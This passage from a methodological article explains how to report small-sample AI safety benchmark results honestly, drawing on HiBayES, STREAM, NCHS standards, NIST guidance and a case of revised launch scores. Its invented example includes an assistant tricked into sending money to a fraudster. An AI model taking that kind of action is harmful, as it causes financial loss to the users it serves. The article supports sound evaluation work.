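When categories are large, that prior has little effect on the estimates. Luettgau and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. Their prior for σ had a scale of only 0.1, which makes large differences between categories very unlikely in advance. The estimates were still 47% for coding and 84% for reasoning, close to each category's own average, because thousands of answers outweighed the prior.

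With 12 cases per category, the prior can determine the result. A given σ corresponds to a pooling weight of about 1/(σ² × P × (1 − P)) − 1. The next table applies this formula to the invented categories, using the scales of three priors from the institute's work. The third comes from optstop, a program introduced in *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) for deciding when an evaluation has enough data.

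| Value of σ | Where a prior has this scale | Approximate weight | Category A | Category H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | HiBayES, differences between subjects | 650 | 18% | 19% |
| 0.5 | HiBayES, differences between models | 25 | 13% | 26% |
| 1 | optstop, differences between test cases | 6 | 6% | 34% |

Luettgau et al. and Pilditch chose these priors for other data, and a full analysis would adjust σ a little to fit the results. But someone who copied the first prior into a test with 12 cases per category would report eight nearly identical rates and might mistake their similarity for a finding. A pooled table therefore needs to include the prior or weight and the raw counts.

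Luettgau and colleagues say that their approach needs no correction for multiple comparisons, since one model estimates all the categories together. The argument is sound up to a point, because pooling pulls extreme estimates toward the average, and those are the results most likely to mislead someone who looks for the largest gap. But this protection depends on estimating σ well, and eight small categories give a poor estimate.

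Their rule for declaring two results equivalent is riskier. It treats two systems as equivalent if the narrower interval lies entirely inside the wider one. Suppose one category has 18 unsafe outcomes in 96 cases, with an interval of 12% to 28%, and another has 2 in 12, with an interval of 5% to 45%. The first interval lies inside the second only because the second category has so few cases, and that category's true rate could be 40%. Before claiming that two rates are equivalent, a team should state the largest difference it would ignore and show that the whole interval for the difference falls within that limit.

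The HiBayES example also shows that an overall score depends on how much each category counts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average over all the questions was about 78%, because most of them were reasoning questions. The statistical model's overall estimate was roughly two thirds, midway between the scores for the two subjects. The invented team avoids this problem because its categories are the same size, but a report with unequal categories should state whether it weights them equally or by number of cases.

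### What a directional finding needs

Teams that know their samples are small often make the weaker claim that their numbers are imprecise but "directional". A directional finding identifies which of two rates is higher, with stated support, and makes no claim about the size of the gap. With small samples, the order of the two rates is often wrong too.

Suppose two categories have true unsafe rates of 20% and 25%. With n cases in each, the standard error of the observed gap is √((0.16 + 0.1875)/n), or 17 points for 12 cases. The true gap of 5 points is then 0.29 standard errors. Under a normal approximation that ignores ties, the observed order is wrong about 38% of the time with 12 cases per category, 20% with 96 and 3% with 500. Reducing the chance of a wrong order below 5% takes about 380 cases per category. Ties are common in small categories. When they are counted separately, two categories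 of 12 cases appear in the right order about 52% of the time, tie 19% of the time and appear in the wrong order 29% of the time.

A team doesn't know the true rates, but it can calculate how strongly its data support ranking one category above another. Category H had five unsafe outcomes and category G had four. With uniform priors, the probability that H has the higher true rate is about 66%, or odds of two to one. Calling this result directional would imply much stronger evidence.

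Careful work can also call results consistent with other reports without measuring the support. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) summarises a study of 14 models in over 500 benchmark runs. It calls the findings preliminary but "directionally consistent" with reports of a gap between benchmark scores and real use. That is reasonable as background, but to count as evidence it would need the number of reports that agree and disagree, and some account of how they were found.

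Agreement across categories can be evidence of which version is safer, even when every category is small. Suppose the team measured the unprotected assistant on the same cases and it had more unsafe outcomes than the protected one in all eight categories. If neither version were safer and ties were impossible, there would be a 1 in 256 chance of all eight comparisons favouring the protected assistant. The result would therefore be good evidence that the safeguards help overall, but weak evidence of how much they help in any one category. This reasoning requires that the team planned the comparison in advance and that the report includes any categories that went the other way.

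### Errors of sign and magnitude

Requiring statistical significance before reporting a difference does not always prevent errors in its direction or size. In *Beyond Power Calculations*, Gelman and Carlin (2014) imagine repeating a study many times and looking only at the repeats that reach significance. The type S (sign) error rate is the share of those results that point in the wrong direction. The exaggeration ratio, which measures type M (magnitude) error, is the average size of those results divided by the size of the true effect.

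For true rates of 20% and 25%, their method gives the following, again using a bell curve:

| Cases per category | Wrong order, all results | Chance of a significant result | Wrong direction, significant results | Exaggeration ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 38% | 6% | 20% | 8 |
| 96 | 20% | 13% | 2% | 3 |
| 500 | 3% | 47% | about 0.01% | 1.4 |

If the true gap between two categories is 5 percentage points and each has 12 cases, an observed gap must be at least 33 points to be statistically significant. Every significant result is therefore more than six times too large, and one in five puts the categories in the wrong order. Adding cases corrects the order sooner than the size. With 96 cases per category, significant results seldom have the order wrong, but they are still three times too large on average.

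Gelman and Carlin's main example is a study of 2,972 people, which reported that 56% of the most attractive parents' first-born children were girls, compared with 48% for everyone else. The 8-point gap was statistically significant, with a standard error of 3.3 points. But earlier research had mostly found differences of about 1 point or less in the ratio of girls to boys. If the true difference were 1 point, a significant result from this study would have the wrong sign 19% of the time and be eight times too large on average. These figures almost match those for the 12-case categories, because in both cases the true gap is about 0.3 standard errors. Even a study with thousands of participants can therefore produce these errors if the true difference is small enough.

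The calculation needs a plausible true effect from outside the study, because the observed effect is probably exaggerated. For a safety benchmark, the plausible effect might be the gap between similar categories in earlier, larger tests. If the team only has a guess, it should label the calculation "assumed" and repeat it for several values, as Gelman and Carlin do.

Statisticians disagree about how useful these measures are. Gelman (2016), in *More on my paper with John Carlin on Type M and Type S errors*, says he would not usually use them himself because he doesn't want to summarise results by statistical significance. Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as rhetorical tool*, was surprised by this because the original paper quite forcefully recommends the calculations, both before and after collecting data. *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* argues that researchers should instead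 test whether an effect exceeds a minimum size that matters, and adjust published effects for selective reporting. The paper says the measures can still be useful for teaching and for discussing studies that didn't follow good practice.

Setting a minimum gap size works better for a team that is still planning. The hypothetical team could decide in advance that only gaps above 5 points matter, and report a difference only if the whole interval for the gap is above 5. The type S and type M calculations suit someone who has a finished table of small categories and wants to know how misleading a large gap could be.

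A team that calls a small-sample result "directional" still has to say which two rates it is comparing, whether it chose them before seeing the results, and how likely it is that the order is right.

### When to publish, flag or merge a category

Government statisticians have to decide constantly which subgroups are too small to report. The US National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS) has a formal rule for percentages, which Parker, Talih and Malec (2017), in *National Center for Health Statistics Data Presentation Standards for Proportions*, set out with their colleagues. It begins with the number of cases and then uses the width of the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval:

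| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 30 cases | Suppress |
| Interval at least 30 points wide | Suppress |
| Interval between 5 and 30 points wide, and more than 130% of the percentage itself | Suppress |
| Interval between 5 and 30 points wide, and at most 130% of the percentage itself | Publish |
| Interval at most 5 points wide, with at least one event | Publish |
| Interval at most 5 points wide, with no events | Send to a statistician for review |

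Suppressing a figure means leaving it out and explaining why in a footnote. The invented benchmark's overall rate would pass because its interval is about 16 points wide, which is less than 90% of 18.75%. All eight category rates would fail at the first step.

Running the same cases more times wouldn't bring these categories up to the minimum of 30. Parker and colleagues also apply that minimum to the effective sample size, which adjusts for similarity between cases. If randomness accounts for about 40% of the variance within each category, as in the earlier example, five runs of each of 12 cases give about as much information as 18 independent cases. Unlimited runs would give about as much as 20.

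These cut-offs are conventions. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the parent agency of NCHS, describes the standards in *Reliability of Estimates* as one set of guidelines that analysts may consider. The cut-offs are also not unusually strict. Parker (2022) reports in *NCHS Data Presentation Standards for Rates and Counts* that they generally led NCHS to publish more estimates than its earlier criteria did.

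The 130% test suits safety benchmarks badly because an interval is wide relative to a small percentage. When unsafe outcomes are rare, a category needs about 11 of them to pass, unless it has enough cases to bring the interval under 5 percentage points. A category with no unsafe outcomes would need 72 cases to reach the review stage. Suppression could also hide harm. If the team removed category H from its report because 12 cases are too few, readers would never learn about its five unsafe outcomes.

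A safety report can solve the second problem by always publishing counts, even when it suppresses percentages. "5 unsafe outcomes in 12 cases" is a fact about what happened, however small the category. Similarly, Parker and colleagues say that analysts writing shorter reports can justify publishing an important but unreliable estimate if they mark it as unreliable. A safety report should also describe each very serious failure individually, such as an assistant sending money to a fraudster, whatever the size of its category.

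Merging small categories is often better than suppressing them. Parker and colleagues note that combining subgroups gives less uncertain estimates and may suit a report better even when each subgroup passes the NCHS tests alone. Suppose categories A, D, E and G all concern private data, and the other four concern harmful actions. The merged private-data group has 8 unsafe outcomes in 48 cases (17%), and the harmful-actions group has 10 in 48 (21%). The harmful-actions group passes the tests, but the private-data group narrowly fails because the width of its interval (7% to 30%) is 136% of the rate.

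The team should merge categories by subject, and decide on the merges before it sees the results. Otherwise it could hide almost any problem by merging its worst category with its best. Pilditch writes that fine groupings in optstop need more observations, while coarse ones give a precise estimate sooner but can hide real differences.

If the distinction between two categories is too important to lose by merging them, the team needs more cases. Optstop and *Don't Pass@k* both recommend adding samples until the intervals are as narrow as the evaluator specified in advance. That is safer than adding cases until one category looks worse than another, because chance will often produce a clear-looking gap at some point. In Pilditch's nine validation tests, stopping once the intervals were narrow enough saved between 57% and 97% of the planned runs, and the overall conclusions were equivalent to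 those of the full tests. But optstop determines how often to run existing cases, so a category with 12 cases would still need new ones.

The wordings below fit different levels of support. The first four use the invented results, and the last two use made-up counts for larger categories that the team chose in advance to compare.

| Support | Model wording |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 30 cases, some unsafe | "Category G: 4 unsafe outcomes in 12 cases, too few to estimate a rate." |
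| Fewer than 30 cases, none unsafe | "Category A: no unsafe outcomes in 12 cases. The true rate could be as high as 26%." |
| Extreme category, picked after the results | "Category H had the most unsafe outcomes, 5 of 12. Eight equal categories would produce a count this high about 38% of the time." |
| At least 30 cases, interval too wide | "Private data: 8 of 48 unsafe (95% interval 7% to 30%). This estimate is imprecise." |
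| Direction only | "Payment tasks probably have a higher unsafe rate than calendar tasks (15 of 48 against 7 of 48, probability 97%). We make no claim about the size of the gap." |
| Direction and size | "The unsafe rate is 10 to 26 points higher for payment tasks than for calendar tasks (60 of 200 against 24 of 200)." |

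## Writing up the results

The invented team can correct its report without running another test, because its problems all lie in how the report presents the 96 runs. The original results page had the headline "unsafe behaviour nearly halved, from 35% to 18.8%" above this table:

| | Unsafe rate |
|---|---|
| Without safeguards | 35% |
| With safeguards | 18.8% |
| Reduction | 46% |
| Category A | 0.0% |
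| Categories B and C, each | 8.3% |
| Categories D and E, each | 16.7% |
| Category F | 25.0% |
| Category G | 33.3% |
| Category H | 41.7% |

The corrected page has the headline "The assistant behaved unsafely in 18 of 96 test cases. We have not tested it without its safeguards." Its table has more columns and fewer claims:

| Category | Unsafe outcomes | Test cases | Runs per case | 95% interval | Provenance |
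|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 18 | 96 | 1 | 12% to 28% | Measured here |
| A | 0 | 12 | 1 | 0% to 26% | Measured here |
| B and C, each | 1 | 12 | 1 | 0.2% to 38% | Measured here |
| D and E, each | 2 | 12 | 1 | 2% to 48% | Measured here |
| F | 3 | 12 | 1 | 5% to 57% | Measured here |
| G | 4 | 12 | 1 | 10% to 65% | Measured here |
| H | 5 | 12 | 1 | 15% to 72% | Measured here |

A note under the table explains the baseline: "We did not measure how often the assistant behaves unsafely without its safeguards. Before testing, we guessed about 35% of the time, and thought anything from 15% to 60% was plausible. If the true rate is above about 28%, the safeguards reduced unsafe behaviour."

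The team made these changes:

- The count of 18 replaces the rate of 18.8%, whose decimal place suggested a precision that 96 runs can't give.
- The intervals, calculated with the Clopper-Pearson method, show how far the true rate for similar cases could be from the observed one.
- The column for runs per case warns readers that the team doesn't know which failures would happen again.
- The provenance column tells readers that they can ask for the file of runs behind any row.
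- The 35% has moved to the note, because readers would assume that two numbers in the same column came from the same kind of test.
- The 46% reduction has gone, because it depended on the guess.
- The categories have counts instead of percentages, because a single outcome in twelve changes the rate by eight points.

The page also needs a line giving the assistant's exact version, its settings, the test dates, the grader and the number of crashed runs. If the team later runs the unprotected assistant, they can add the result to the table as a new row, with an interval for the difference between the protected and unprotected versions.

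### What reporting standards require

Several documents set out what a safety report should contain, though none formally covers the invented test. The most detailed is STREAM, a standard for chemical and biological tests by McCaslin and colleagues. It has 28 criteria for model reports, the documents that developers publish alongside new AI models. A report earns half credit for meeting a criterion's minimum and full credit for giving more detail. These criteria are the closest to the invented team's problems:

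| Subject | Minimum | Full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Test cases | How many the model faced | If the developer used only some of a test's cases, the full number and how it chose them |
| Uncertainty | A confidence interval or similar measure | The number of runs behind each figure |
| Human baseline: people | Their number and qualifications | How the developer recruited them |
| Human baseline: results | Summary statistics | Uncertainty, and any differences from the AI's test |
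| Human baseline: conditions | Time allowed and resources | Incentives, and time actually spent |
| No human baseline | The reason, and another comparison | Support for the reason, and the comparison's main uncertainties |

The standard requires "an appropriate measure of statistical uncertainty" but lets evaluators choose the measure. In McCaslin and colleagues' own example, a fictional model averages 47.3% over ten runs of a test, with a 95% interval of 42.1% to 52.5%. The standard deviation is 8.2 points, and 1.96 × 8.2/√10 is 5.1 points, almost exactly half the width of that interval. The interval therefore seems to account for chance differences between runs but not for the choice of questions. A developer who copied the example would meet the criterion, but readers might wrongly apply the interval to similar questions in general.

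McCaslin and colleagues accept two reasons for having no human baseline. Collecting one may be infeasible because of cost, law or safety, or it may be uninformative, for instance if weaker models already far outperform experts. The developer must then offer another comparison. If the model isn't among the most advanced, this can be a stronger model's score. A panel of experts can also decide which scores would be worrying, as long as the report describes how they decided. An unexplained guess like the invented 35% would not qualify. McCaslin and colleagues also warn that comparing models only with other models can hide a dangerous level of ability, because the comparison models keep improving too.

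STREAM concerns only the quality of reporting, so a clear report on a badly designed test can earn full credit.

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced NIST AI 800-2, a broader draft guide of voluntary practices, in January 2026. The comment period closed on 31 March, and no final version seems to have followed. Princeton University's comment on the draft describes one practice on statistical analysis and another on qualifying claims. A third is to "consider reporting both aggregate statistics and item-level results". The draft treats the number of runs per case mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The Princeton researchers, who run each task five times in their own work, want repeated runs to be a basic requirement and say nobody should present single-run results "as establishing reliable capability".

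*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on NIST's draft. The network's members are nine countries and the European Union. The guide advises evaluators to "run multiple trials per item" as their budget allows, record how many they ran and report uncertainty. It also says baselines should be "statistically robust". It excludes tests of how likely a system is to behave in a certain way, such as the invented one, but this advice applies equally to them.

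One of the network's rules of thumb is risky for small tests. Evaluators often adjust prompts and settings to get the best performance from a model, and the guide sensibly tells them to do this on separate cases from the final test. It suggests keeping 20% to 30% of cases for the final test, though only as a starting point. That would leave the invented team with 19 to 29 cases. If 5 of 24 cases ended unsafely, the Wilson interval would run from about 9% to 40%.

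The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also covers statistics. The code is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the AI Act, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Its safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), applies to models that pose systemic risks. The chapter's glossary gives examples of ways to show that an evaluation is sound, including "large enough sample sizes", "measuring statistical significance and statistical power" and rerunning evaluations under different conditions, but sets no minimum for any of them.

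Another part of the code depends more directly on sample size. A developer can treat a new model as no riskier than an older, safe one if, among other conditions, its benchmark scores are no higher, "within a negligible margin of error". Suppose the older model answers 30 of 100 questions about dangerous substances correctly and the new one answers 35. The 95% interval for the gap is −8 to 18 points, so the difference isn't statistically significant, but a margin of 13 points either way is too wide to call negligible. Showing that the two models are within five points of each other would take about 650 questions each, by the formula for independent samples, even if both scored exactly 30%. The code also tells developers to allow "a sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement error, so a small test should make them more cautious about claiming that two models are equally safe.

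### How three model reports compared with STREAM

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) checks the spring 2025 reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM. For most evaluations, two of the three researchers judged each criterion independently, then all three settled disagreements. They invited the companies to object before publication.

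| Report | Best-reported evaluation: criteria met at least in part |
|---|---|
| o3 | 11 of 20 that applied |
| Claude Opus 4 | 11 of 23 that applied |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 19 that applied |

Reed and colleagues counted 23 criteria overall. Sixteen of them were met, at least in part, by one or more reports. No report met any of the other seven, which include giving an example question and stating what result would have changed the developer's conclusion.

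All three companies used a version of the same virology test. Only Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals for its results, but it left out human scores, which OpenAI and Anthropic both included. Readers need both the intervals and the human scores to judge whether a model outperforms experts by more than chance would explain.

When Reed and colleagues added published expert scores to the Gemini results, Gemini appeared to outperform experts on three tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. But as they point out, the experts had taken a harder version of the virology test, in which they had to select every correct answer, while Gemini had to select only one. OpenAI's o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on the easier version, but 44% and 35% on the harder one. A paper that copies a human baseline from another should therefore note how that test differed.

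These reports were among the most detailed of their time, and all three came out before STREAM. The audit therefore can't show how well typical or more recent reports comply. All three auditors also helped write the standard.

### Figures that changed after publication

OpenAI announced its GPT-6 Astra model on 3 September 2026 in a blog post with a table of benchmark scores, and changed several of the scores within hours. In the *Fortune* article *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) traced the changes through archived copies of the post. The table also includes scores for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

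| Figure | First version | Later that day | Next day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, hallucination rate | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| Sol, hallucination rate | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| Sol, ExploitBench (hacking) | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5%, under review |
| Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |

OpenAI told Forlini that "most evaluations have noise within a few percentage points", depending on the checkpoint (the saved version of the model), the scaffold and the run. Of these, only the differences between runs are due to chance. OpenAI chose the checkpoint and scaffold, and could have listed them beside each score. It explained the ExploitBench change by saying that the 11.5% came from a reasoning level that customers can't buy, which isn't chance either. Both hallucination rates returned to exactly their original values, which would rarely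 happen with new runs, so OpenAI was probably switching between two existing sets of results.

A few percentage points can also be a large change when the rate is low. Astra's hallucination rate fell by 2.2 points, from 4.2% to 2%, a drop of more than half. Reliably distinguishing those two rates takes about 970 test cases per version. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy pointed out that OpenAI's more technical report on Astra did not give the number of cases for this test.

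Readers can infer that the mathematics test, FrontierMath, probably had 41 problems. All its scores in the table fit whole-number counts out of 41, as does Astra's unchanged 97.6% (40 of 41), and no smaller total fits. If so, Fable 5.1 solved 36 problems, then 32 and then 34, and its fall of nearly ten points was a difference of four problems. The Wilson interval for 34 of 41 is 69% to 91%. Some larger totals, such as 82, would also fit, so it would be better to state the count than to leave readers to infer it.

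A dated change log would have explained the rest. Each entry needs the old and new figures, the reason for the change, and the number of cases and runs behind each figure. The ExploitBench entry might read (the number of cases is invented): "3 September, 5:15 pm. GPT-5.6 Sol changed from 5.5% to 11.5%. Same 200 cases, one run each, at a higher reasoning level that customers can't use." Readers would know that Sol hadn't improved and that the new figure shouldn't be used to compare products. OpenAI usually takes rival companies' scores from published leaderboards, so those figures need the label "copied" and the date they were copied.

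Run counts would also help readers interpret the post's disclaimer that "evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort". If a company tests a model at five effort levels with the same true performance, and chance gives each score a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the highest score will be about 1.7 points too high on average.

Not every change favoured OpenAI. On a healthcare test, two Anthropic models' scores rose by 1.5 and 1.9 points. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, told Forlini that late changes are not unusual, because the model and test settings often change in the days before a launch. He would like companies to report what changed in a test whenever they revise a score.

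### When each case can run only once

Repeated runs can be very expensive when an agent works for hours on each task. If running one case once cost $200, the invented team would pay about $19,000 to run its 96 cases once and $96,000 to run them five times. The International Network acknowledges that outside evaluators often have limited resources, and says that what they should prioritise is an open question.

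For an average unsafe rate, one run per case is enough, and extra money is often better spent on new cases. But the report must make clear what a single run can't show. A team that can afford only one run per case should disclose at least:

- the number of test cases, unsafe outcomes and crashed runs;
- a plain statement such as "we ran each case once, so we don't know which outcomes would recur";
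- the 95% interval and the method behind it;
- the system's exact version and settings, the test dates and the grader;
- the source and provenance label of every comparison figure;
- the outcome of each case or, if the cases are too sensitive to publish, a statement from an independent body that has seen them.

None of this requires another run. When McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers to their own criteria, many of the answers needed only a few sentences.

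Rerunning a small random sample would tell the team more. Repeating 20 of the 96 cases would add about a fifth to the number of runs. If none of the 20 outcomes changed, up to 14% of all cases could still give a different outcome on a second run, by the one-sided limit, so the team could not call the assistant consistent. But they could rule out that it fails at random on every case, because about 30% of outcomes would then change at the observed unsafe rate. The sample must include cases that ended safely as well as failures.

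### Proof that a behaviour can occur

Too many qualifications can hide a serious warning. Suppose that in one of category H's five unsafe outcomes, the assistant sent money to a fraudster. That case shows that the assistant can be tricked into doing this, but a manager who reads "5 of 12, 95% interval 15% to 72%, too few cases to estimate a rate" may conclude that the team found nothing definite.

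The wide interval describes uncertainty about how often the assistant behaves unsafely, but one verified case is enough to prove that it can send money to a fraudster. McCaslin and colleagues likewise recommend reporting a model's maximum score as well as its average, because a single answer containing dangerous information about weapons could do serious harm even if the model's average performance isn't worrying.

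Some of the grader's verdicts may be false alarms, so to verify a failure, someone on the team should read the full record, confirm that the payment went through in the test environment, and check that a faulty prompt or tool didn't cause it. The team doesn't have to reproduce the failure. If the assistant had a 5% chance of making the payment on each attempt, there would be a 36% chance that 20 further attempts were all safe.

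A high benchmark score is weaker proof than a verified action, because luck can raise a score. In McCaslin and colleagues' example, the average score is 47.3% and the standard deviation is 8.2 points. The best of ten runs would then be about 60% on average, and the best of 100 about 68%, with no change in the model's capability. A report that gives a maximum score should therefore also give the number of runs. A report of a verified failure should say how many attempts the team made and under what conditions, because a failure in ordinary use is more worrying than one that took thousands of deliberate attacks.

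The invented report could put the failure directly under its headline: "In one test case, the assistant sent money to a fraudster. We read the full record and confirmed the payment. We tested 12 situations in this category, once each, so we don't know how often this would happen." The company can act on the confirmed failure immediately by requiring a person to approve every payment. It would need more test cases before deciding whether to remove that requirement.
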